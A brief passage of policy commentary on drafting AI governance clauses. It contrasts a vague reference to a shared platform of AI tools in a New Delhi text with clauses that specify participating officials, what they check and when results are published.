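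Drafters can make such a clause as vague as the New Delhi passage on a shared platform of AI tools. A reference to a specialised forum is more likely to matter if they specify which officials will take part, what they will check and when they will publish the results.
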